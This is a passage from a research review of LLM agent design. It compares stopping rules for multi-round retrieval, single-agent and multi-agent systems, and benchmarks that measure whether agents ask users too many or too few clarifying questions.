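These targets favour continuing for two reasons. The best score along a recorded run is known only in hindsight, so it probably overstates what a system choosing in real time can achieve. The reward also does not penalise searches, unlike the value of information rule, so the only reason to stop early is that more text might make the answer worse.

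Park and colleagues compared their method with always making ten searches and with prompting the model to decide. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers out of 1,000 questions per benchmark, and the average number of searches where published.

| Benchmark | Ten searches every time | Prompted to stop | Stop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 34.5% | 34.2% (7.6 searches) | 36.8% (8.6 searches) |
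| 2WikiMultihopQA | 64.9% | 64.9% (5.0 searches) | 68.2% (5.1 searches) |
| HotpotQA | 51.0% | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| HotpotQA, using the CoRAG system | 55.0% | 54.9% | 54.7% |

In the second row, Stop-RAG made about as many searches as the prompted model but answered 33 more questions correctly, so its advantage came from stopping at better points. The last row shows a small loss of three questions. CoRAG's answer model had been trained to expect a fixed number of searches, and Park and colleagues suggest that this made it better at ignoring irrelevant text. A simpler version of Stop-RAG, trained only on whether stopping beat continuing, scored 33.3% on MuSiQue, lower than never stopping early.

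A stopping rule can work without training. *TASR* (2026) stops when the model gives the same answer twice in a row and its adjusted confidence margin is above 0.25. Across three models and two benchmarks, this achieved 94.8% of the score of a fixed five rounds with 62.6% of the calls, and beat a fixed three rounds by 3.42 points. The researchers picked the rule from 381 candidates, so it may do worse on new tasks. It can also stop on a wrong answer that the model repeats, which is common when every search returns the same pages.

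### Checking every required fact

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) bases the decision to stop searching on the evidence found, not on the model's confidence. The system starts with a list of claims that an answer would need, such as who directed a film and where the director was born. After each search, a small verifier compares the new sentences with each claim and labels the claim as matched, partly matched or unsupported. The search stops only when every claim is matched.

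They first applied it to a 3-billion-parameter agent that rarely stopped on its own and used all eight allowed rounds on 78–88% of questions.

| Benchmark | Average rounds, without and with HALT | Correct answers, without and with HALT |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 5.52 → 3.46 | 18.4% → 19.9% |
| HotpotQA | 5.71 → 3.15 | 30.6% → 29.7% |
| MuSiQue | 5.56 → 4.47 | 8.3% → 8.6% |

In these runs, the claims came from the benchmarks' notes on which facts each answer needs, and a real assistant has no such notes. When a model wrote the claims from the question alone, the savings shrank to 17%, 18% and 2%, and accuracy still did not fall meaningfully.

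A 7-billion-parameter agent had the opposite problem. It nearly always stopped before using up its rounds, and on 51–79% of questions it stopped before the verifier had matched every claim. Roh and Han forced the agent to continue on those questions until every claim was matched or the rounds ran out. With model-written claims, accuracy over all questions rose by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, 2.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 3.6 on MuSiQue. The gains came mostly from questions where the extra searches completed the evidence. On the HotpotQA questions in this group, accuracy was slightly higher when the agent stopped once the evidence was complete (32.3%) than when it used all eight rounds (31.1%).

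With model-written claims, the method reduced waiting time on HotpotQA from 47.4 to 40.6 seconds per question. But it used more tokens overall because the verifier reads so many sentences, an increase that counting only searches would not have shown. All of these tests used a small pool of documents that always contained the answer.

The Personal Health Agent could use a similar list. For a reply about improving sleep, the list might include bedtimes, wake-up times and the user's reason for staying up late. A reviewer could then check the findings against each item instead of giving one verdict on the whole draft.

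### Training the agent to act on its own judgement

An alternative to adding a judge is to train the searching model to stop at the right time. The usual comparison is Search-R1, which learns to search by reinforcement learning and receives a reward only for a correct final answer.

Sun and colleagues changed the reward after measuring the effect of search depth. During training, the model writes a provisional answer after every search. Searches up to the first correct answer earn a reward, which is larger the sooner that answer comes, and later searches incur a penalty. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 48.0% accuracy on six benchmarks with 1.27 searches per question, while Search-R1 averaged 46.8% with 2.36.

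Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, look for a mismatch between what the model reports about its own knowledge and what it does. At each step in training, a separate prompt asks the model whether it could answer the question confidently. The difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" is its belief score:

Belief score = P(yes) − P(no)

Searching with a positive score counts as over-searching, and answering with a negative score counts as under-searching. The reward combines the share of consistent steps with whether the final answer is right:

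Reward = correctness × (1 + 0.1 × share of consistent steps)

Correctness is scored as 1 or 0, so a model that is consistently mistaken gets no reward. When Qi and colleagues also rewarded consistency in runs that ended in a wrong answer, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 41.7% to 39.6% and the model searched less.

Across seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 45.4% with 1.74 searches per question. Search-R1 scored 39.6% with 2.61. The strongest competing method, GiGPO, scored 43.9% with only 1.25, so part of MetaRAG's lead over it may come from extra searching. The ablations on the smaller model point to a trade-off between accuracy and searches:

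| Training signal | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.7% | 1.60 |
| No reward for consistency | 41.9% | 2.14 |
| Discourage over-searching only | 41.3% | 1.33 |
| Discourage under-searching only | 42.4% | 2.56 |

The consistency reward cut searches by about a quarter but did not improve accuracy. The accuracy gain came from another part of the method, an instruction to check a proposed action before taking it. On BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder research test, MetaRAG led the other 7-billion-parameter agents but answered only 3.49% of questions correctly, and stopping at the right time does little for an agent that can't find the evidence.

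### Why a good judge can stop at the wrong time

Luo's study, published in August 2026, explains why a judge can look good in testing and do badly when it controls a loop. Researchers usually test a judge on a collection of separate states, each consisting of a question and the evidence gathered so far, and count how often its verdict is right. In a running system, the judge sees the states in order, and its first "stop" ends the run. With a score s at each state and a threshold θ, the stopping point is:

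τ = the first t at which s(t) ≥ θ

If the judge wrongly stops the loop at the first state, its accuracy on later states doesn't matter. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 10% of states with too little evidence, and a question passes through three such states before the evidence is complete. If the errors are independent, the run ends too early in 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of cases. Wrongly continuing does much less harm, because the judge can still stop the loop after the next search.

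Luo left Search-R1 unchanged and added only a judge that could end the search early. In an exploratory test on 200 HotpotQA questions, Luo used a separate prompt to get an answer at each state without affecting the run. At 143 of the 523 points where Search-R1 chose to search again (27.3%), the correct answer was already available. On 60 questions, the extra searches were unnecessary but did no harm. On another ten, the system had a correct answer available but ended with a wrong one. Perfect stopping would therefore have raised accuracy from 46.5% to at most 51.5%, or removed about a quarter of the searches without changing accuracy.

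A judge trained only on yes-or-no labels failed to capture that benefit. It became better at ranking states by readiness, with average precision (a measure of how highly the good stopping points rank) rising from 0.732 to 0.828. But when it controlled the loop, average searches fell from 2.64 to 1.43 and accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5%. Training the judge to also describe the missing information, as in S2G-RAG, cut its wrong "stop" verdicts from 99 to 24 and raised accuracy to 35.5%. Having to name a gap seems to make a premature "stop" less likely, although this part of the study was small and exploratory.

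For the main test, Luo trained a 2-billion-parameter judge of this second kind on 900 other questions and fixed the threshold in advance. The plan allowed accuracy to fall by at most two points. On 800 new questions, the judge removed 77 of 2,081 searches (3.7%), and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%, with six answers becoming wrong and one becoming right. The judge saved about 15 searches for each net correct answer lost, not counting its own computation.

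The test met its criteria, but Luo concludes that the rule is not safe. The judge ended 69 runs early, and in 27 of them (39%) the correct answer was not yet available. Most of these 27 stops did not lower the average, mainly because Search-R1 would have got the question wrong anyway. A user whose question was among the 69 would still have had good reason to distrust the decision to stop. The judge also stopped safely on only 42 of the 294 questions where it could have done so.

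The threshold was supposed to prevent this. Luo chose it so that at least 90% of "stop" verdicts would be right on a validation set. It achieved 91% there, but on only 11 verdicts, and 62% on the new questions. A developer who wants a dependable gate needs many more "stop" verdicts from the judge, ideally on the system that the gate will control. In a pilot, Luo also attached SIM-RAG's released critic to Search-R1, for which it had not been trained. Across 200 answers, the critic changed eight from right to wrong and corrected none.

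The same arithmetic applies to the Personal Health Agent, where a single "NO" sends the draft. Its reviewer's errors should therefore be counted per conversation, not only on isolated drafts.

### When no search can supply the answer

Most of these benchmarks contain only answerable questions, so they reward persistence. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also includes unanswerable ones. Search made models more accurate on the answerable questions but worse at declining the unanswerable ones. The problem was greatest in reasoning models, when search results were unreliable, and in long conversations, where one needless search tended to lead to others. Models declined much more often when the retrieved text directly showed that the question was unanswerable.

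HALT handled missing evidence better, at least when it had the benchmark's own claims. When Roh and Han replaced the small pool of documents with all of Wikipedia, the agent's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.6% to 10.9%, and HALT found complete evidence for only 6.4% of questions, down from 67.6%. Accuracy on those questions was 39.1%, so complete coverage was a useful sign of which answers to trust. On nearly all the other questions, however, the agent kept searching as before.

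A judge that can only answer "sufficient" or "search again" has no good option when only the user knows the answer. In the sleep example, it would keep asking the data agent about the late nights until it reached the round limit, unless it had a rule like the Personal Health Agent's for ending the loop in that situation. A data agent can help by replying that the band doesn't record reasons, whereas a search engine seldom returns such a clear negative. Some search agents can also ask the user, but the experiments here had no user to ask.

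## Comparisons of whole systems with a single agent

The search experiments changed one part of a system and kept the rest the same. Evaluations of complete assistants usually compare a finished system with a simpler one, as the test of the Personal Health Agent does. This can show that the finished system is better, but seldom why.

### How people rated the Personal Health Agent

Heydari and colleagues compared their system, the Personal Health Agent, with two others, and all three ran on Gemini 2.0 Pro. One was a single agent, rebuilt from earlier research, that writes code, searches the web and works through a problem step by step. The other was a parallel system with the same three specialists, which each answered every message independently before an orchestrator merged their answers.

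The researchers drew 50 people from a dataset of wearable and health records, five for each of ten common health profiles, such as healthy people training for a goal. They worked with primary care physicians to write a background story and a set of health needs for each person. A smaller Gemini model then played each person in a separate conversation with each system and ended the conversation when it judged that the system had met the person's needs. This produced 150 transcripts.

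Twenty lay raters who had used wearable devices read every transcript while imagining themselves as the person in it. Five professionals with backgrounds in health coaching read the same transcripts and judged them as experts. No rater knew which system had written which replies.

| Measure | Personal Health Agent | Parallel system | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked best by lay raters | 48.7% | 24.8% | 26.5% |
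| Overall quality, lay raters | 85.1% | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Use of relevant personal data, lay raters | 70.3% | 54.9% | 59.7% |
| Ranked best for quality by experts | 80.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| Overall quality, experts | 84.8% | 70.8% | 65.2% |
| Use of relevant personal data, experts | 69.4% | 46.9% | 44.9% |
| Asks the necessary clarifying questions, experts | 77.6% | 49.4% | 38.6% |
| Model calls per reply | 6.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
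| Average response time | 205 seconds | 244 seconds | 36 seconds |

Lay raters ranked the Personal Health Agent first almost half the time and last about a fifth of the time. Random ranking would have put each of the three systems first a third of the time. The lay ratings of overall quality were less than three points apart, so most lay raters found all three systems good and slightly preferred one of them.

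Experts saw much larger differences than users did. Heydari and colleagues suggest that professionals notice a lack of technical depth that users miss. The questionnaire may also have contributed, because it asked experts about coaching skills such as supporting the user's independence and setting specific, measurable goals. The Personal Health Agent's coach has instructions for these skills, while the single agent's published instructions contain no coaching method. On supporting independence, experts gave the Personal Health Agent 81.2% and the single agent 48.9%.

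The raters read finished transcripts, so they never had to wait for a reply. At the average response times, a user would have waited about 38 minutes for the system's eleven replies in one sample conversation from the paper's supplement, compared with about seven minutes for the single agent. Some people who preferred the Personal Health Agent after reading the transcripts might have quit before the conversation ended. The paper gives no token counts. Its limitations section lists the system's response time as 244 seconds, which is the parallel system's figure in the results.

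### Why the ratings do not isolate the review

Heydari and colleagues credit the coherence of the conversations to "iterative reflection and memory", but they did not test either feature separately. The Personal Health Agent also chooses a team for each request, gives each agent its own question, and runs the supporting agents before the main agent. The order alone could explain much of the advantage, since a coach that receives the sleep records before it writes has less reason to ask about them. Memory probably mattered least, because each test was a single conversation and the parallel system's orchestrator could read the conversation history.

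The baselines' prompts may also have weakened their results. The prompt for the parallel system's orchestrator included the instruction "Do not directly include any of the insights in the response." This was probably meant to stop it from pasting in the specialists' text, but a model could read it as a reason to leave out the user's figures. Lay raters scored the parallel system lower than the single agent on using personal data, even though the parallel system's data science agent worked on every message. The single agent's printed prompt describes activity, sleep and profile data but does not mention blood tests, although the paper states that all three systems had access to the same data.

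The review is meant to prevent needless questions, but none of the 18 items on the lay questionnaire or the 24 on the expert one counts them. The closest items penalise asking too few questions. Lay raters could give the lowest score for understanding preferences to an agent that made suggestions without asking about the user's situation, and experts judged whether the agent had missed crucial clarifying questions. An assistant that asked for a bedtime already in the records would lose no points on the expert item. It might lose points for failing to use personal data. The Personal Health Agent led by a wide margin on use of personal data, but running the data agent first would produce the same lead.

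The simulated user also made the burden of answering questions harder to see. The model playing each person had that person's data and could give a bedtime immediately and without irritation, so a needless question would look like a smooth exchange in the transcript. Raters were also instructed not to worry about numerical accuracy, so they probably would not have marked down a wrong average from the data agent.

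The number of ratings makes the evidence look larger than it is. The 20 lay raters produced 3,000 sets of ratings, but each system held only 50 conversations, one per person. A second conversation with the same person might have gone differently, and having more raters read the same transcript does not measure how much conversations vary.

### An ablation that would settle it

To measure what the review contributes, researchers would have to keep the Personal Health Agent's team selection, order, memory and model the same, and vary only what happens after the first draft. Five versions would cover the main explanations.

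| Version | What happens to the draft |
|---|---|
| Full system | The reviewer questions supporting agents, and the system rewrites |
| No review | The system sends the draft |
| Rereading only | The reviewer may request a rewrite but not new information |
| Rule in the first prompt | The system sends the draft, but the coach's first instructions forbid asking for recorded data |
| Extra computation | The coach gets the tokens that the review would have used and writes a longer or second draft |

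If the fourth version did as well as the full system, one added sentence could replace the review. If the third version did as well, the follow-up questions would be unnecessary, and the benefit would come from rewriting with information the coach already had.

Every version should answer the same message at the same point in the same conversation. Otherwise an early difference changes what the user writes next, and the conversations are no longer comparable. The test should include people who did not wear their band at night, because they must be asked about bedtime and a system that had learned never to ask would fail. Researchers could then check each question in the final reply against the available records and count needless and missing questions. They should also record tokens and waiting time.

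*MAS-Loop* (Lin, Yang and Qin, 2026) uses a before-and-after design that would suit part of this test. A team of agents attempts a task, then a second model diagnoses what went wrong from the record of the run, without seeing the correct answer. The second model makes one limited change to the team, and the revised team attempts the same task. This refinement raised scores on every benchmark tested. When the second model proposes no change, the original team runs again, and the orchestrator's training ignores any difference in score because it can only be due to chance. An evaluation of a review step needs the same kind of repeat run to measure how much results vary by chance.

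Unlike the Personal Health Agent, which revises a reply, the method revises the team. Several of the permitted changes, such as adding an agent or allowing more search rounds, also add computation, so a gain from refinement may not come from the diagnosis alone.

### One agent and several under the same token limit

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (April 2026) compares a single agent with five team designs. To control for computation, it gives every design the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before its final answer. The study used two sets of questions that require linking several facts, and tested Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the debate design, two agents answer and criticise each other's answers, then a third call chooses the final answer.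 Another design splits the work among two solvers, a fact extractor, and a sceptic. A third design passes notes along a chain of agents that each handle one step.

These are the average accuracies over all models and question sets:

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Specialist roles | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.6% |
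| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 38.7% |

The teams were ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any design to reason usefully. The single agent's lead was largest at mid-range budgets and had almost disappeared at 10,000 tokens, except over the chain. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set at 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0%, the standard single agent 41.9%, and a single agent prompted to think longer 45.5%. The title therefore overstates the result a little, because a team with a large budget often did about as well as a single agent.

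Not all the designs used the full thinking-token limit. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used an average of 217–286 thinking tokens as a single agent, depending on whether it got the question right, and 483–565 as a chain. The chain did worse despite using about twice as many thinking tokens.

An analysis of individual questions at that limit suggests why. Of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 right only as a single agent and 72 right only as a chain. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, and tended to drift away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the right answer was in the chain's notes but not in its final answer. The chain did best when a wide search ended with a check against the conditions in the question. This supports including the original question in a review, as the Personal Health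 Agent does.

Since no agent in the study has a tool, it tests whether splitting up the thinking helps, and not whether another agent's records do.

### Which tasks suit several agents

Heydari, Gu and several of their co-authors also worked on a broader comparison that does include tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and design. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompts and tools were identical across designs. Each single agent faced four kinds of team:

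- Independent agents, whose answers the system joined together without comparing them.
- Agents that debated with one another.
- Agents under an orchestrator that checked their work, the design closest to the Personal Health Agent.
- A hybrid with both an orchestrator and direct messages between agents.

| Task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
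| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Computer tasks at the command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Across all tasks and team designs, the average change relative to the single agent was −0.3%. The last column makes the teams look better than they would in practice, because a developer would have to choose a design before seeing the results.

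The reasons for the extreme results are visible in the records of individual runs. In financial analysis, one agent could study company filings while others covered news and operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in sequence did not study any of them in enough depth. In Minecraft, making an item could require looking up the recipe, moving the materials, and crafting. The orchestrator gave each step to a different agent, but looking up a recipe was instant and every agent could see the inventory, so only the agent that crafted the item did necessary work.

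Matching the budgets again did not make token use equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps and the reasoning tokens, but they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the team with an orchestrator. Their overall success rates were almost the same, 46.6% and 46.3%, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens by that measure. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation, and the teams' results on the other tasks look worse than the success rates suggest once token use is counted.

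Kim and colleagues counted failures to use information already established during the task, an error similar to asking for a bedtime that is already in the findings. This count is an indirect measure of what a reviewing orchestrator does. The rate of these omissions fell from 15.8–25.2% at baseline to 8.3% with an orchestrator, and contradictions also became less common. The success rate did not rise, however, so on average the losses from coordination roughly offset the gains from checking.

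From these results, Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb, similar to the break-even accuracy for revision, that several agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule fitted 94% of 16 model-and-task pairs in software repair and command-line work, but its statistical support is weaker than the paper implies. It depends on how the effect of adding agents changes with the single agent's score, and that relationship is only suggestive after a correction for testing many relationships at once. The effect of the single agent's score itself holds up best after the correction, but it mostly shows that tasks that are easier for one agent are easier for several. The command-line tasks also show that a low single-agent score does not guarantee a gain from adding agents. Both the command-line and software repair tests used only 20 examples per combination, so each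 result has a margin of roughly 20 points either way.

On web research, teams with strong supporting agents and a weaker orchestrator beat teams with the reverse arrangement in all three model families, so a better data agent may help more than a better reviewer. Kim and colleagues estimate that splitting a fixed budget among more than three or four agents leaves each with too little to reason well. Looking only at token use per agent can hide this strain on the budget. In teams building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, while total use kept rising.

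### Weak agents, strong agents and false information

The real tasks in that comparison differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which property favours a team. In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) built artificial arithmetic problems in which they could vary one property at a time. The properties were the length of a chain of dependent steps, the number of intermediate results to carry forward, the number of results that feed into one step, the number of independent problems, and the number of steps with false information attached. They trained an orchestrator to design a team for each problem and compared the team with a single agent running on the same model as its members.

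When the team members ran on a weak model, Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the team beat the single agent on everything except long chains of dependent steps. When they ran on OpenAI's much stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the advantage disappeared on all four properties that did not involve false information. Ke and colleagues conclude that a team helps most when its members come close to solving the task but can't do so reliably.

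Problems with false information were the exception. In these, a note told the reader to verify a figure and then gave a wrong one. The single agent often accepted the wrong figure, and its accuracy was close to zero even with the strong model. The trained team did much better, in one example by adding an agent that warned the others about misleading notes. This result matters for any assistant that reads other agents' findings, but the team's advantage depended on its training. When Ke and colleagues left the false notes out of the orchestrator's training, the team's accuracy also fell to nearly zero. The single agent had no training on the problems, and the paper does not describe matching the two designs' token use.

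Ke and colleagues also tested standard methods on public benchmarks, including AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All the tests used GPT-OSS-120B. The results allow a rough comparison between reviewing an answer and fetching more information.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | HotpotQA | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
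| Answer once, step by step | 50.0% | 45.0% | 60.5% | 33.6% | 1.1% |
| Sample several answers and take the most common | 57.5% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 35.5% | 0.8% |
| Review and revise the answer | 60.8% | 50.4% | 62.4% | 36.6% | 1.0% |
| Search over several rounds | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 46.4% | 8.6% |
| Trained orchestrator | 66.3% | 61.3% | 65.2% | 49.0% | 11.0% |

Revision beat a single answer on four of the five benchmarks but did no better overall than taking the most common of several answers, so extra attempts could explain most of its gain. On the two benchmarks that require looking things up, search helped far more than review. The trained orchestrator scored highest on all five, but on AIME and GPQA Ke and colleagues allowed it only one supporting agent, and it learned to give that agent the whole problem. Its lead on those two benchmarks came from choosing a good method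 and setting it up well. On BrowseComp-Plus it usually ran three or four searches in parallel, which fits the financial analysis result but uses more computation than one search agent.

### Reviewers that run on different models

Agents that run on the same model may share its blind spots, which would limit what one agent can find in another's draft. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave each question to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and a new proposal restarted the voting. The group scored 87.4% on GPQA's hardest questions, compared with 85.9% for its best member. It scored 88.0% compared with 87.4% on a test of following instructions, and 68.3% compared with 69.6% on a test of reasoning about stories. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the group used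 at least four times as many model calls.

The group does have one practical advantage, because no single model was best on all three benchmarks and a developer may not know in advance which one to choose. At least one member found the right answer on 95.5% of the GPQA questions, but the group rejected a correct answer on about 8% of them. In one such case, Claude correctly worked out that a very bright star would overload a telescope's detector, but the group chose a more detailed answer that was wrong.

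When models voting on answers could see earlier votes, the first answer to receive a vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. When they could see which model had written each answer, ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2% of questions, mostly because models voted for their own answers. A reviewing agent should probably judge a draft before it sees another reviewer's verdict, and without being told which model wrote it.

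### Separate expertise or extra computation

Heydari and colleagues justify separate agents by comparing them to human health teams, in which a data analyst, a clinician and a coach know different things. Separate agents also let developers test each specialist separately and trace a claim in the reply to its source. But the researchers' principle of simplicity is to use a simpler design when agents have similar abilities. All of the Personal Health Agent's specialists run on Gemini, so their expertise consists of different instructions and tools, and one agent with all of those tools could in principle do the same work. The argument for separate agents is much stronger when one agent cannot hold all the data, as in PFedMA, where data holders cannot share their raw records.

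The results with equal token limits support the view that the gains come from computation, as does the narrowing of the gap on MAS-Orchestra's problems as the model improved. The Personal Health Agent doesn't fully fit this explanation. Both groups of raters preferred it to the parallel system, even though the parallel system made more model calls (7.0 against 6.5) and took longer to reply. Calls are only a rough measure of computation, but something about how the system organised the work probably mattered. It could have been the choice of team, the order of the agents, the review, or the parallel system's awkward merging instruction.

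The sleep request looks more like the Minecraft task than the financial one. The assistant has to look up the bedtimes and then give advice, which leaves little to divide between agents. A team would be better suited to a user's question about why their resting heart rate has risen over the past three months. Separate agents could analyse sleep, exercise and blood tests at the same time, and a reviewer could then question any agent that had left a gap.

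## Tests with simulated users of asking too much or too little

The raters of the Personal Health Agent did not count its needless questions. Researchers who test agents on simulated users can count such questions because they decide in advance what each request omits and where the agent could find it.

### Who holds the missing information

To score a question, a test has to establish whether the task required the information and where it was.

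| | In the prompt or conversation | In data or tools | Only with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The task needs it** | Use it. Asking is over-asking. | Look it up. Asking the user is over-asking. | Ask. Guessing is under-asking. |
| **The task doesn't need it** | Don't ask | Don't ask | Don't ask |

An assistant can ask a needless question in five of the six cells, but it can ask too little in only one. The middle cell of the top row also allows a third kind of error, in which an assistant that could read the band's records guesses a bedtime without looking it up or asking anyone.

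The number of questions alone doesn't show these differences. For the sleep request, an assistant that asks only about the user's bedtime and one that asks only what keeps them up both score one question. An assistant that guesses everything scores zero and looks best.

*iPrefBench*, published in October 2026, tests phone agents on 130 tasks with missing details. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash messaged the user least, an average of 0.08 times per task, and completed 30.0% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 sent an average of 0.35 messages per task, obtained about four times as many of the details that only the user knew, and completed 47.7%.

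### Ways to score a question

One task in *iPrefBench* is "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The user's past reservations identify the restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. The researchers label every omitted detail as either inferable from the history or "ask-only". A language model then splits the agent's messages into separate requests and matches each one to an ask-only detail, if it can. Two scores follow:

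Recall = ask-only details obtained / all ask-only details

Precision = ask-only details obtained / all requests made

If an agent asks which restaurant, what time, and then what time again, and these three requests obtain one of the two ask-only details, its recall is 50% and its precision is 33%. Where possible, reviewers also chose ask-only values that differ from the app's default settings, so an agent is unlikely to succeed by accepting the defaults.

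Precision treats inferable, irrelevant and repeated requests alike. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, separate some of them. They took fully specified office, coding and tool-use tasks, deleted one or two pieces of information, and ran agents on the results to see which deletions caused failure. A language model then labelled the agents' questions. Three of its flags make up the category of over-clarification:

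- Redundant, if the agent repeats a question or asks about something already provided.
- Unnecessary, if it asks about something that nobody removed or that the task clearly states.
- Excessive cost, if it asks at least three questions and gains little from them.

A separate flag covers questions the agent could have answered by exploring, such as asking for a file name visible in a folder. The general description of over-clarification includes information the agent could infer, but this flag belongs to a different category, question targeting, along with failing to ask about a critical gap. The flag is the closest match to the bedtime question, so an assistant could have a low over-clarification rate and still ask users for information already on file.

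In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) add a test of whether the answer was useful. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 research questions, mostly built from Chinese sources. Each question breaks down into checkpoints, some of which have a description that is false or fits several people, products or dates. The agent can search, ask the user or answer. If it asks about the right ambiguity, the simulated user gives it a clue.

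Question accuracy = well-targeted questions / all checkpoints where the agent asked

Clarification-to-advance rate = well-targeted questions that led to a solved checkpoint / all checkpoints where the agent asked

Both scores ignore the checkpoints where the agent should have asked and didn't. Suppose two agents each reach 50 ambiguous checkpoints and ask questions at no others:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
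|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints where it asks | 10 | 40 |
| Well-targeted questions | 9 | 30 |
| Solved after a well-targeted question | 8 | 26 |
| Question accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Clarification-to-advance rate | 80% | 65% |
| Ambiguities it asked about correctly | 18% | 60% |

Agent A scores higher than agent B on both published formulas, but agent B resolves more than three times as many ambiguities by asking. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max behaved like agent A. Of the eleven models, it had the highest question accuracy (94.7%) and the highest clarification-to-advance rate (89.5%), but it asked only 0.07 questions per task, so those scores rest on perhaps 15 to 20 questions. It also had the lowest share of correct final answers, 12.3%. Tao and colleagues therefore also report detection F1, the F1 score for recognising where a question is needed, on which Qwen scored 16.0%.

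*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on 263 pairs of tasks rather than on the questions they ask. The two versions in each pair differ in a single change to the request, the data or the tools. In one version the agent should carry out the task, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. One that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

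Pairs of simulated users would suit the sleep assistant, with one user whose band has logged every night and another who never wore it to bed. However, Liu and colleagues give equal credit for refusing and asking, and end the run after either one, so their test can't show whether an agent would have asked a good question.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a voice agent moves the conversation forward, remembers what the caller has said and avoids repeating itself over a whole call. A separate conciseness score penalises giving the caller too many details or questions at once. These ratings cover needless questions without requiring a list of who knew what, but a poor rating doesn't show which cell of the grid the agent got wrong.

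### How often agents fail to ask

The percentages published with *iPrefBench* are consistent with a total of 113 ask-only details, so the number of requests behind each score can be calculated. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent did everything correctly.

| Agent | Requests to the user | Useful | Needless | Ask-only details never obtained | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
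| Claude Opus 5 | 76 | 50 | 26 | 63 | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48 | 29 | 19 | 84 | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 27 | 8 | 86 | 36.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 95 | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17 | 12 | 5 | 101 | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to clarify first | 226 | 96 | 130 | 17 | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 34 | 24 | 10 | 89 | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, told to clarify first | 128 | 78 | 50 | 35 | 35.4% |

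By default, all the agents asked too little far more often than too much. Even Claude Opus 5 missed more than two details for every needless question it asked.

The researchers read failed runs by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B to find out why they failed. In some, the agent never noticed that it had a decision to make. For example, one agent was asked to book a round trip but given no dates, and it accepted the dates the app had already filled in. In others, the agent noticed that information was missing and guessed anyway. Qwen's reasoning text often included the question of whether to ask, followed by arguments for guessing. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so a visible obstacle prompted questions more reliably than missing information in the request did.

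Search agents have the same weakness. DiscoBench gives them a user to ask, which the search experiments described earlier did not. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. On versions of the questions without the ambiguities, it reached 71.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40.8% to 81.0%, so much of the difficulty came from the vague wording. Models often responded to an ambiguous checkpoint by searching more than three times and then guessing. At checkpoints that nine of the models all reached, this succeeded 51.9% of the time, compared with 56.5% for guessing after three searches or fewer. The searches had probably turned up several candidates, and another search couldn't establish which one the user meant.

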